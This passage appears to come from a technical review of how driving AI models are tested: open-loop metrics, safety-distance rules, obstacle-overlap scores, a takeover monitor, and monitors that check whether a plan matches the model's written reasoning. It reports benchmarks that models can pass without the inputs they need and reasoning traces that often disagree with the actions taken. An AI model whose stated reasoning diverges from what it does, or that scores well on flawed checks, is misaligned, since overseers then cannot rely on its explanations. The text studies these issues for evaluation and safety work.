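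The judge's instructions address some of the problems above. They require it to work out the scene for itself before examining the traces critically, which should reduce the influence of their wording. They also warn against accepting claims about motion from a single instant unless the geometry is unambiguous. Alpamayo 1.5 receives several frames from each camera by default, so it may have evidence of motion that its judge lacks.

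The instructions also identify lane assignment as the judges' most common error. Alpamayo also makes this error. In one scene that Karnik and colleagues illustrate, it treated a van in the next lane as blocking its own. The judge is therefore least reliable on claims about lane assignment, which particularly need checking.

Karnik and colleagues had a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, judge traces from a random subset of 100 scenes, and it approved 67.8% of the traces. Chance could explain part of the difference between the two judges' approval rates in such a small sample. But the researchers' prediction program also flagged a smaller share of the traces that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected (71.2%) than of those that Opus 5 rejected (86.4%). The two judges probably reject somewhat different traces, and comparing them cannot show which is right.

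Foutter and colleagues checked their model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, against four people on all five links, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table gives the average kappa over pairs of judges, and Gemini's matches with the majority view where there was one.

| Link | Gemini matched the majority | κ, Gemini and one person | κ, two people |
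|---|---|---|---|
| Images to scene description | 78 of 90 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| Scene description to justification | 79 of 91 | 0.385 | 0.526 |
| Justification to meta-action | 90 of 95 | 0.720 | 0.685 |
| Meta-action to trajectory | 83 of 94 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Justification to trajectory | 83 of 94 | 0.628 | 0.587 |

Gemini's agreement with individual people was weakest on the link from scene description to justification. It matched the majority in 79 of 91 cases (87%), but Foutter and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.523 for that comparison. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, as can happen when both sides give most traces the same verdict.

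Gemini's instructions for this link were to check the justification against the camera image and ignore the scene description. In practice, this was a second test of grounding, and a particularly important one because it covered the reasons given for the manoeuvre. The paper's main text, however, describes the link as the step from the scene description to the justification.

On the first link, Gemini agreed with three of the four annotators less than they agreed with one another. Its average kappa with them was 0.57, while their average with one another was 0.69. When all four annotators are included, Gemini seems to agree with people slightly better than they agree with each other, but only because the fourth annotator's kappa with the other three was just 0.26 or 0.27. The fourth annotator was not necessarily wrong and may have applied a different standard.

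The instructions given to Gemini also set a looser standard than Yu and colleagues did. They allowed objects that were "plausibly present" in the image and did not require omissions to be counted as errors, so a description that left out the pedestrian could pass.

Gemini judged all five links in one query, so it received plots of the planned path and speed along with the camera image. Its instructions were to use only the image when judging grounding. Huang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that this instruction is enough, since a model given the path may find support for it in the scene. Judging grounding in a separate query, without the plots, would remove that influence.

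## How is the planned action tested on its own?

A planned trajectory is a list of positions, so a program can score it without interpreting any words, as long as it has something to compare the positions with. Testers use a human driver's path, a rule about safe distances, the space that obstacles occupy, or the outcome of driving in a simulator, but a dangerous plan can pass any of these four tests.

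### Distance from a human path

In the pedestrian example, average displacement error did not distinguish a safe stop from a dangerous one. A safe plan can also score worse than one that crashes. For example, a car is travelling at 8 metres per second towards a parked van. The recorded driver moved 3 metres to the left to pass it and was 40 metres down the road after five seconds. A plan that waits behind the van ends about 25 metres from the driver's recorded position. A plan that drives into the van at the recorded speed stays within about 3 metres of the recorded position, so it scores far better.

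A model can also score well without camera or lidar input. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a small network only 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a route command. Its plans were on average 0.29 metres from the human path, against 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based model. Part of the advantage came from the route command, which the benchmark derives from the recorded future. If the car moves more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds, the command is "turn left". Without the command, the network's error was 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues called their model an impractical toy and attributed its success to flaws in the test.

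In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) also removed the past positions, because a human driver had produced them, and still matched the best models. They then damaged VAD's inputs one at a time. The table gives averages over three seconds of planned driving. The last column is the share of plans that hit the edge of the road, a measure Li and colleagues added.

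| Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions | Road-edge hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Motion data and route command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed input halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| VAD, speed input set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

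Blank images reduced VAD's object detection score to zero but moved its plans only 9 centimetres further from the human path. Halving the speed input, with the cameras working normally, moved them by almost 3 metres. This is largely because 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, and on a straight road the current speed is nearly enough to predict the next three seconds. Predicting from speed fails in cases like the pedestrian example, where the car has been holding 8 metres per second and now has to stop.

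### What newer benchmarks changed

Those two studies describe benchmarks as of 2023. Newer ones use harder scenes and accept more than one good path. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, released 4,021 segments from the logs of the robotaxi company Waymo, chosen for events that make up less than 0.03% of its driving. For each validation segment, trained raters scored three different five-second paths from 0 to 10, at least one of which had to be acceptable. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency.

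A program then scores a model's plan by its distance from the rated paths, three and five seconds ahead:

score = rating × 0.1^max(0, e − 1)

Here e is the larger of the plan's forward and sideways errors, each divided by the tolerance for that direction. A plan within both tolerances gets the full rating, and beyond them the score falls steeply. The program keeps the best score over the three rated paths, averages the scores for the two times, and sets a minimum of 4.

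The tolerances are generous. For a car that starts at 8 metres per second, the forward tolerance is 3.4 metres after three seconds and 6.1 metres after five. Suppose raters gave 10 to the path that stops two metres before the crossing. Plan A, which stops two metres inside the crossing, is between 1 and 3 metres ahead of that path at three seconds and at most 4 metres ahead at five, so it also scores 10. It would still score 10 if the raters had given 2 to a path that stopped where Plan A does, because only the best match counts. A plan to continue at full speed would score 4.

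The ratings add information beyond how close a planned path is to the human one. Of 19 models submitted to Waymo's leaderboard, WayNet was among the closest to the human paths, but its rater-based score was well below most of the others. Xu and colleagues also point out that collision-based scores need labelled positions for every obstacle, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds, and that they penalise a car for leaving the road even when this avoids an accident.

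Speed history may still help a model on this dataset. Raters chose a moment for scoring when the recorded car had already begun to respond, for instance by braking. Xu and colleagues intended this to avoid bias from the motion history, but they also give models four seconds of that history, and a model may be able to extrapolate the braking from it.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, likewise provide reference paths for several manoeuvres in a thousand unusual scenes. They tested their scoring method on simulated drives by one model, SimLingo. The new score had a correlation of 0.59 with closed-loop driving results, compared with −0.45 for distance from a single path (negative because a larger distance is worse). The new score's correlation is stronger, but it still accounts for only about 35% of the variation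 in those results. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from July 2026, still lists the older test, nuScenes, among the common benchmarks and advises treating all open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence.

### A minimum following distance

Checking a plan against a safety rule doesn't require a human driver's path for comparison, so any number of different plans can pass. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, rather than to keep it out of every accident, because no car can rule out being hit by others.

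One rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another vehicle. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives it as

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_f. The rear car keeps accelerating at a until it responds, then brakes at only b_r, the least that one can reasonably expect of it.

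Take a rear car at 15 metres per second, a front car at 10, a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, with braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one:

1. During the response time, the rear car covers 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 7.9 metres and reaches 16.5 metres per second.
2. Braking from that speed takes 16.5² / 8 = 34.0 metres.
3. The front car stops within 10² / 16 = 6.25 metres.
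4. The smallest safe gap is 7.9 + 34.0 − 6.25, or about 35.7 metres.

Suppose the system's perception places the front car 40 metres ahead when it is really 30 metres ahead. A checker that uses this perception finds that 40 metres exceeds the required 35.7 and passes a plan to keep following at the same speed. Its arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the same wrong distance as the planner. The true gap is almost 6 metres too short, and if both cars then behaved as the formula assumes, the rear car would hit the front one at about 6.7 metres per second, or 24 km/h.

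An error in speed causes a similar problem by changing the required gap itself. If the front car is travelling at 5 metres per second and perception reports 10, the checker still calculates a required gap of 35.7 metres instead of the correct 40.3. Missing an object altogether is worse, because the checker then has no gap to calculate. If the pedestrian is absent from the object list, the checker finds no broken distance rule when the car drives over the crossing.

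Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat these as sensing errors, separate from planning errors. They propose that at least two independent sensing subsystems should be able to detect any object, and that engineers validate each subsystem offline on large labelled datasets. A tester can take an equivalent precaution by giving the rule true positions from a simulator, or measurements from a sensor that the planner does not use.

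The verdict also depends on the values used in the formula. If a wet road limited the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the required gap would be 47 metres, so a real gap of 40 metres would fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave these values to be settled with regulators.

### Overlap with an obstacle

A more direct test is whether the car would pass through something solid. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, measure this as footprint intrusion. A program moves the car's footprint, the area of ground it covers, along the planned trajectory and checks whether it overlaps the obstacle's footprint at any point. The intrusion rate is the share of sampled trajectories with an overlap. If two of a model's six trajectories for a scene cut through a parked car, the intrusion rate for that scene is 33%. Alpamayo 1.5 had a rate of 58.1% in simulated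 scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane.

The obstacle's position comes from the simulator or from labels, so the test includes obstacles the planner missed. But the intrusion rate measures only contact. It is zero for a car that stops on the crossing with its bumper a hand's width from the pedestrian, so Cercola and colleagues also report the smallest distance between the two footprints.

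A plan can also avoid an obstacle by never getting near it. Cercola and colleagues stress-tested VaVAM, a model that plans from video and receives no separate speed data, by replacing the video with a single repeated frame. Footprint intrusion fell to zero because, without any motion in the video, VaVAM produced trajectories too short to reach the obstacle. The model therefore got a perfect score without the information it needed to drive.

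The table above shows the same weakness. With its speed input set to zero, VAD planned to stay almost still. Its plans were then furthest from the human path, but its rate of road-edge hits was at its lowest, 1.23%. Its collision rate rose to 7.98%, presumably because the recorded traffic kept moving through the place where the car had stopped.

VaVAM also did well with normal video from recorded drives, where its intrusion rate was much lower than Alpamayo 1.5's. But when the two models drove the same scenes in closed loop, they collided at the same rate, and VaVAM left the drivable surface in most runs. It tended to swerve, and the footprint intrusion metric counts a swerve off the road as successful avoidance.

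A tester can catch both problems by measuring more than overlap. Checking how far the plan travels in the same scene without the obstacle reveals a model that barely moves, and checking whether the plan crosses the road edge reveals one that swerves off the road. These measures are needed together because improving one can worsen another. UniAD, another camera-based model, has an optional step that bends its planned path away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge hits from 1.72% to 7.83%.

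Even the overlap calculation needs checking. Some programs divide the road into squares and register a collision when the car and an object share one. Zhai and colleagues found that, with squares 0.5 metres wide, about 2% of the human drivers' paths in nuScenes counted as collisions, although none of those drivers had hit anything. The share was 3% with 0.6-metre squares.

### Driving in a simulator

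Open-loop tests leave out other road users' reactions. They also cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the car recovers from a mistake, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A car on the road replans several times a second, each time from wherever the last plan left it. A plan that would stop slightly too late may do no harm if the next one brakes harder, but a drift of a few centimetres per plan may take the car out of its lane. Closed-loop simulation captures these effects. Replanning does not always help, however. Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 still ran into stationary vehicles when it could replan all the way up to them.

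Closed-loop results usually come as a driving score, which for tests in the CARLA simulator is

driving score = average over routes of (share of route completed × penalty factor)

The penalty factor starts at 1 and shrinks with every violation. If a collision halves it, a car that finishes its route but hits someone scores 50%, the same as a car that drives half the route without a violation and then stops. Readers can't learn much about safety from the score unless collisions are reported separately.

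Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a simulator is as hard to validate as the driving software. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts one planner's accident rate to within one in a billion hours. They then change the planner, and once in a hundred million hours the new version makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model how people react to that manoeuvre, since the old planner never made it. Showing that the simulator is accurate for the old planner therefore doesn't guarantee that it is accurate for the new one.

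This is a strong objection to using simulated miles to prove that a car's accident rate is very low, but it matters less when the purpose is to find faults. If a car repeatedly drives into a stationary vehicle in plain view, engineers have a fault to investigate even if the simulated traffic isn't perfectly realistic.

### A monitor that can take over

The same kinds of test can run while a car is driving. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built a monitor that checks each plan from a driving model and takes control if the plan appears dangerous. It does not use any written reasoning. It works in four steps:

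1. The BEVFormer detector turns the camera images into a map of the surroundings. The monitor needs the position, speed, heading and size of each road user, along with fixed obstacles, road boundaries, stop signs and red lights.
2. The monitor predicts three seconds of movement. It assumes that pedestrians keep their present speed and direction, and it enlarges every moving object's outline to allow for error.
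3. It records a hazard if the car's outline will overlap another and the plan is not postponing the collision, if the car will pass a stop signal without stopping, or if it has come to a standstill for no valid reason.
4. After enough hazards in recent frames, a rule-based driver takes over, steers round obstacles and keeps its distance. The model gets control back after a run of frames without hazards.

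In the pedestrian example, a car travelling at a constant 8 metres per second reaches the crossing after 2.75 seconds, just inside the three-second limit. The monitor would detect the danger at once, as long as BEVFormer had detected the pedestrian.

Wang and colleagues tested Argus with three driving models on 220 short CARLA routes. They ran it once with BEVFormer's detections and once with exact information from the simulator, which shows how much imperfect perception reduces performance.

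| Model | Driving score: alone | With detections | With exact scene | Collisions per km: alone | With detections | With exact scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.3 | 60.2 | 64.7 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 44.6 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 43.3 | 67.0 | 71.5 | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus roughly halved collisions even with imperfect detections. The average gain in driving score on these routes was 54%. The paper's headline figure of 150% also includes 20 long routes on which the models alone scored between 0.4 and 0.8 out of 100. With Argus and BEVFormer, they scored between 1.6 and 2.1. This percentage gain is large because the starting scores were so low. No model completed any of the long routes without a violation.

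Stop signals show the effect of imperfect perception most clearly. TCP alone failed to obey them 0.21 times per kilometre. Adding Argus with BEVFormer reduced this only to 0.17, while Argus with exact information reduced it to zero. The rule for stopping was the same in both Argus runs, so the remaining failures came from the information the monitor received about the scene.

Argus also intervened more often than necessary. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation. With BEVFormer, 63.9% of takeovers met this test, and takeovers preceded 94.2% of violations. With exact information, the figures were 69.1% and 97.0%. A needless takeover is less harmful than a missed one, but sudden braking on a real road can cause a crash. The rule-based driver's speed formula assumes braking of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary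 tyres allow on a dry road, so the formula would need different settings in a real car.

Wang and colleagues offer a formal guarantee that Argus keeps the car in a safe state if its perception and its model of how things move are accurate. The runs with exact information met the first condition, because the simulator gave Argus the current position of every road user. Argus still had to predict where they would go next, and the cars still had about four collisions per kilometre.

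## How is the plan compared with the reasoning that came with it?

Whether a plan counts as matching its reasoning trace depends heavily on which line researchers measure sideways movement from. A car that keeps to its lane round a right-hand bend ends up well to the right of the line it was first pointing along, and some published tests count that as steering right.

### What the positions leave out

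Yu and colleagues identify two difficulties. The first is that different phrases, such as "move over", "merge right" and "position for the upcoming turn", can all describe the same manoeuvre. The second is that traces describe movement relative to lanes, crossings and other vehicles, and a trajectory contains none of these. In the pedestrian example, the positions show that the car stops after 20 metres, but whether it stops before the crossing depends on where the crossing begins. Similarly, "keep lane" depends on the shape of the lane, and "keep distance" on the position of the vehicle in front.

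A plan counts as inconsistent if it contradicts the manoeuvre stated in the reasoning trace, omits it, or departs too far from it to carry it out. For example, a plan that only slows down is inconsistent when the trace calls for a complete stop. Human annotators checked 100 plans from Alpamayo 1.5, all with traces that had already passed the reliability test, and found 26 inconsistent.

### Three monitors

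Yu and colleagues then built three monitors, programs that try to find the inconsistent plans automatically.

The label-matching monitor uses Alpamayo-R1's list of meta-actions. It labels the trace with a dictionary of 200 phrases and the plan with thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature. The pair passes only if every manoeuvre in the trace appears among the plan's labels, in the same order. The monitor is a reconstruction of the check NVIDIA used in training and may differ from it.

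The raw-position monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, usually a large language model. The judge receives the trace and one planned position for every 0.8 seconds, with the car's speed, sideways speed and acceleration at each. Sideways movement is measured as distance from a straight line drawn ahead of the car at the start. The judge gives a score from 1 (the plan contradicts the trace) to 5 (a clear match), and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

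The lane-aware monitor gives the judge the same information plus the plan's position relative to the lane. A program takes a detailed map from the simulator, lists the routes open to the car, and chooses the one with the smallest value of

e₀² + e₁² + … + e₆₄²

where e₀ is the car's current distance from the lane centre and the other terms are its distances at the 64 planned positions.

In one example, the lane bends right and the reasoning trace reads "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The plan ends 6.58 metres to the right of the straight line, and the raw-position monitor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, classed the pair as inconsistent. Measured from the lane centre, however, the car starts 0.96 metres to the right and ends 0.54 metres to the left, so it moves 1.5 metres left while following the road. The same judge accepted the plan when given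 those numbers.

Choosing the route that best fits the plan can hide a mismatch between the plan and the trace. If the trace proposes going straight on at a junction and the plan turns right, the program will probably choose the right-hand route, and the lane offsets will show the car well centred in its lane. The judge can still detect the turn from the raw positions and the change of heading, which it also receives.

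### How many disagreements the monitors found

The usual summary of such a test is F1, which combines precision (here, the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of inconsistent plans that raise an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The four judges were Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open model; Claude Opus 5.5; and Jev 1.14, which returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing text. For each combination that includes a judge, the table shows the run with the median F1 out of three runs.

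| Monitor | Judge | Inconsistent plans found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | None | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Raw positions | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Raw positions | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Raw positions | Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Raw positions | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 |
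| Lane-aware | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

A program that raised an alarm on every plan would have a precision of 0.26, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.41. Label matching scored below that.

The lane information helped mainly by reducing false alarms, which fell from 15 to 4 with Opus 5.5. It mattered more than the quality of the judge, since the small Qwen model with lane information scored higher than Opus 5.5 without it. Across the four judges, it corrected false alarms on 21 different pairs, and on 16 of those the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a metre. Some of the gain may come from the revised scoring guide and different worked examples that the lane-aware judge also received. The sample is also small, so finding 21 of 26 inconsistent plans is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 61% to 93% (a 95% interval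 calculated from the counts).

Some of the remaining errors come from interpreting the trace too literally. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second. It also rejected a "nudge" of about 3 metres as too large, although the annotators accepted it because the car stayed in its lane. Other errors occur because no monitor had the necessary evidence. One trace contained "Keep distance to the lead vehicle", and the plan sped up slightly, from 9.3 to 10.2 metres per second. Qwen classified this as closing the gap, although it had no information about the vehicle in front. The annotators considered the plan consistent and safe.

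### When to raise an alarm, and how long it takes

The cutoff of 2 is a choice. For the lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5, the published rates imply these counts at other cutoffs:

| Alarm if the score is at most | Correct alarms | False alarms | Inconsistent plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 25 | 17 | 1 |
| 4 | 26 | 51 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues suggest using the strictest setting when an alarm triggers a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the loosest when it only saves the plan for later review.

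The model makes a new plan every tenth of a second, so a monitor can also wait for a second alarm. On 92 of the pairs, with Qwen as the judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60. F1 barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.71.

Most of the judges are too slow to check every plan. Label matching takes about 2 milliseconds. With lane information, the median check takes Jev 0.10 seconds, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 3.75 seconds and Qwen3.5-4B 30.5 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the evidence. In the pedestrian example, a car that holds its speed reaches the crossing in 2.75 seconds, a second before DeepSeek would return a verdict. Jev is fast enough, or nearly so, but it raised 22 false alarms on 74 consistent plans. Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, ran in batches, so its time for a single check is unknown.

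### Are disagreeing plans more dangerous?

The annotators also judged whether each plan would create a hazard if the car carried it out. Yu and colleagues did the same for their hazardous set, which contains reliable traces with unsafe plans. That set shrank from 19 cases to 15 when two annotators settled their disagreements. The intervals below are 95% exact binomial intervals calculated from the published counts.

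| Measure | Count | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans among those that disagreed with their traces | 7 of 26 | 27% | 12% to 48% |
| Unsafe plans among those that agreed | 2 of 74 | 3% | 0.3% to 9% |
| Disagreeing plans among the unsafe ones, main set | 7 of 9 | 78% | 40% to 97% |
| Disagreeing plans among the unsafe ones, hazardous set | 10 of 15 | 67% | 38% to 88% |

Plans that disagreed with a reliable trace were about ten times as likely to be unsafe as plans that agreed. The counts are too small to estimate that ratio precisely (a rough interval runs from 2 to 45), but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the nine unsafe plans had been distributed at random among the 100, seven or more would have been among the 26 that disagreed only about once in a thousand times.

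The labels are a weaker point. One annotator again judged most of the pairs for both consistency and safety. The safety label was supposed to be independent of the trace, but a plan that ignores a sensible instruction may look more dangerous to someone who has just read that instruction. A second annotator gave the same labels on all 10 pairs that both judged. In the harder set, the two agreed on consistency in 14 of 18 cases and on safety in 17 of 18.

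No monitor of this kind, however accurate, can catch the two unsafe plans that agreed with their traces or the five in the hazardous set. Those traces were reliable, so the manoeuvre proposed in each was safe, and the danger must lie in how the plan carried it out. Plan A in the pedestrian example is unsafe in this way because it stops inside the crossing.

Yu and colleagues compared their monitors with two that ignore the text. SelfOracle, which they tested in two versions, learns to reproduce camera images from normal driving and raises an alarm when it reproduces a new image badly. Time Headway raises an alarm if another road user is inside the area the car could reach in two seconds.

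| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms on safe plans (of 91) | Flagged in the hazardous set (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, simple version | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational version | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Time Headway | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Label matching | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Raw positions, Opus 5.5 | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 10 |

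The lane-aware monitor found all seven unsafe plans that disagreed with their traces, whichever judge it used. But with Opus 5.5 as the judge, 18 of its 25 alarms were on safe plans. A perfect consistency monitor would have done little better, since 19 of the 26 inconsistent plans were safe. The lane-aware monitor also lost its advantage over raw positions in the hazardous set.

This comparison does not show that reading the trace is better than checking the plan against the surroundings. Yu and colleagues present SelfOracle and Time Headway, which are simple programs, only as reference points. They could not run the takeover monitor Argus because AlpaSim does not provide the traffic-light states and physical boundaries that Argus needs.

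The results also apply only to reliable traces, which people had identified. Of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set of 150, eight came with one of the 50 unreliable traces. For those traces, a plan's agreement with the reasoning may be no evidence that the plan is safe. A monitor in a car would not have labels showing which traces are reliable.

### Testing what a trace states about speed

Speed is easier to check than direction because the check doesn't require knowing the lane. Mayumu and colleagues tested their 300 outputs from Alpamayo-R1 with fixed rules. A stated stop counts as made if the planned speed at the end is below 0.5 metres per second, and a stated deceleration counts if the planned speed falls by more than a set amount. By these rules, 37.9% of stated stops and 31.0% of stated decelerations did not appear in the plan. In 50 of 78 mismatches, the car was slowing or stopping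 in the reasoning trace but continued in the plan.

Some of those stops may have been unfinished when the plan ended. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, reduces a car's speed by 12.8 metres per second over the 6.4 seconds of a plan. A car that started above about 48 km/h would therefore still be moving faster than the limit at the end, even if it was on course to stop at a distant red light. Someone would have to check where the car was meant to stop before counting all 37.9% as mismatches between the reasoning and the plan.

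In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in the CARLA simulator. They classed both the trace and the car's movement as accelerating, maintaining speed or slowing, and counted a match if the classes overlapped. A trace with ambiguous wording could have more than one class. With a stopped car blocking the lane, Alpamayo 1.5's movement matched its trace 96% of the time from more than 20 metres away, but only 13% between 10 and 20 metres. For a crossing pedestrian, the rate fell from 94% to 56% at the same distances, and to 47% within 10 metres.

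Nguyen and colleagues traced this mismatch to timing rather than to the car ignoring its reasoning. The model began slowing early and was crawling well before it reached the obstacle, so it had little speed left to lose while the trace still included an instruction to slow down. The rates may also not carry over to real streets, because CARLA's artificial images are unlike the real recordings on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo.

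### Agreement and planning across ten models

The KITScenes LongTail study by Wagner and colleagues shows that a model can plan well and still rarely match its own words. They tested ten models on 400 unusual scenes, including roadworks, accidents and snow. Their measure of agreement works as follows:

1. It splits the five-second plan into the first three seconds and the last two.
2. It gives each part one of five labels for acceleration, such as "decelerate slightly", and one of five for steering, such as "steer to the left". That makes four labels for the plan.
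3. A small language model turns the matching piece of the trace into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program picks the label whose own numbers are closest.
4. A scene counts as fully coherent only if all four labels match.

The planning score in the table runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for a path like the expert driver's.

| Model | Type | All four labels match | Average share of labels that match | Planning score |
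|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Driving | 14.0% | 56% | 5.06 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving | 15.9% | 61% | 4.69 |
| OneVL | Driving | 39.1% | 77% | 3.91 |
| AutoVLA | Driving | 28.6% | 59% | 3.13 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Robotics | 50.3% | 67% | 3.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 33.4% | 71% | 4.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 38.9% | 73% | 4.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose | 29.7% | 61% | 3.57 |

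Alpamayo 2 Super planned best of the ten models, but its plans fully matched its reasoning traces in only 14% of scenes, compared with 30% to 39% for the general-purpose models. Ranking these models by agreement between plan and trace would therefore put the best planner near the bottom.

The 14% figure overstates the disagreement, because a single mismatch among the four labels fails the whole scene. If each label matched 56% of the time independently of the others, all four would match in about 10% of scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average 61% agreement, but Haiku's rate of full agreement is nearly twice as high, so its mismatches must be concentrated in fewer scenes.

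The models also answered in different formats. Wagner and colleagues gave the general-purpose and robotics models a list of allowed labels and had them state one for each part of the plan. The driving models wrote in their usual style, which for Alpamayo is a short sentence that often names a single decision. Finding four labels in that sentence is harder and more error-prone. The format cannot be the whole explanation, since OneVL also wrote in its own style and reached 39%, while Molmo2-ER, another robotics model, received the list of labels and reached only 3%.

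Cosmos-Reason2's rate, the highest in the table, may be partly artificial. The model often copied the car's past path instead of planning a new one. Wagner and colleagues replaced these copies with a straight path at constant speed, which would match any trace that proposed keeping speed and going straight.

Steering raises a further problem. The measure takes the car's initial heading as its reference and ignores the lane. Above 60 km/h, ending 0.6 metres or more to one side counts as "steer to the left" or "steer to the right". On a steady bend, the sideways distance is roughly

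distance travelled² / (2 × radius of the bend)

At 110 km/h, a car covers about 92 metres in three seconds, so a bend with a radius of 7 kilometres, which few drivers would notice, is enough to move it 0.6 metres sideways. A trace that reads "keep lane" is probably closest to "steer straight", so the trace would fail even though the car did what it described. This is an inference from the published thresholds. Such failures would be more of a problem for a model that writes about lanes than for one prompted to choose among steering labels.

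Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the stated actions or the plan was right when the two disagreed. They converted the stated actions into a path, using a simple model of how a car moves, and scored that path and the original plan. With ties excluded, the stated actions scored better 86% of the time for AutoVLA and 85% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 46% for Alpamayo 1.5 and 38% for Alpamayo 2 Super. They describe the usual case as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder", and the Alpamayo models as the reverse.

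However, the conversion lowers the words' scores. Even the expert driver's own actions scored only 5.93 out of 10 after conversion, because four labels cannot describe a path precisely. "Steer straight" also becomes a straight line, which would take a car off a bend that its plan followed correctly. The 38% and 46% may therefore understate how good Alpamayo's stated decisions are. For AutoVLA and Haiku, the words did better than the plans even after conversion.

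### Left and right of what?

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took scenes in which a model's trace committed the car to moving left or right, and checked which side the plan ended on.

| Model | Dataset | Plans that ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |
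| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |

For Alpamayo 1.5, the 95% interval calculated from the counts is 38% to 54%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The median endpoint of plans paired with "left" was only 0.01 metres from that of plans paired with "right". Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction gives almost no information about where the car will go.

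They judged direction by the sideways position of the plan's last point, without using the lane. By that test, the plan that nudged left round the trash bin would count as going right. Gentle bends can have the same effect. At 8 metres per second, a car covers about 51 metres in 6.4 seconds, and a bend with a radius under about 870 metres cancels a 1.5-metre nudge in the other direction. At 15 metres per second, a radius of 3 kilometres is enough.

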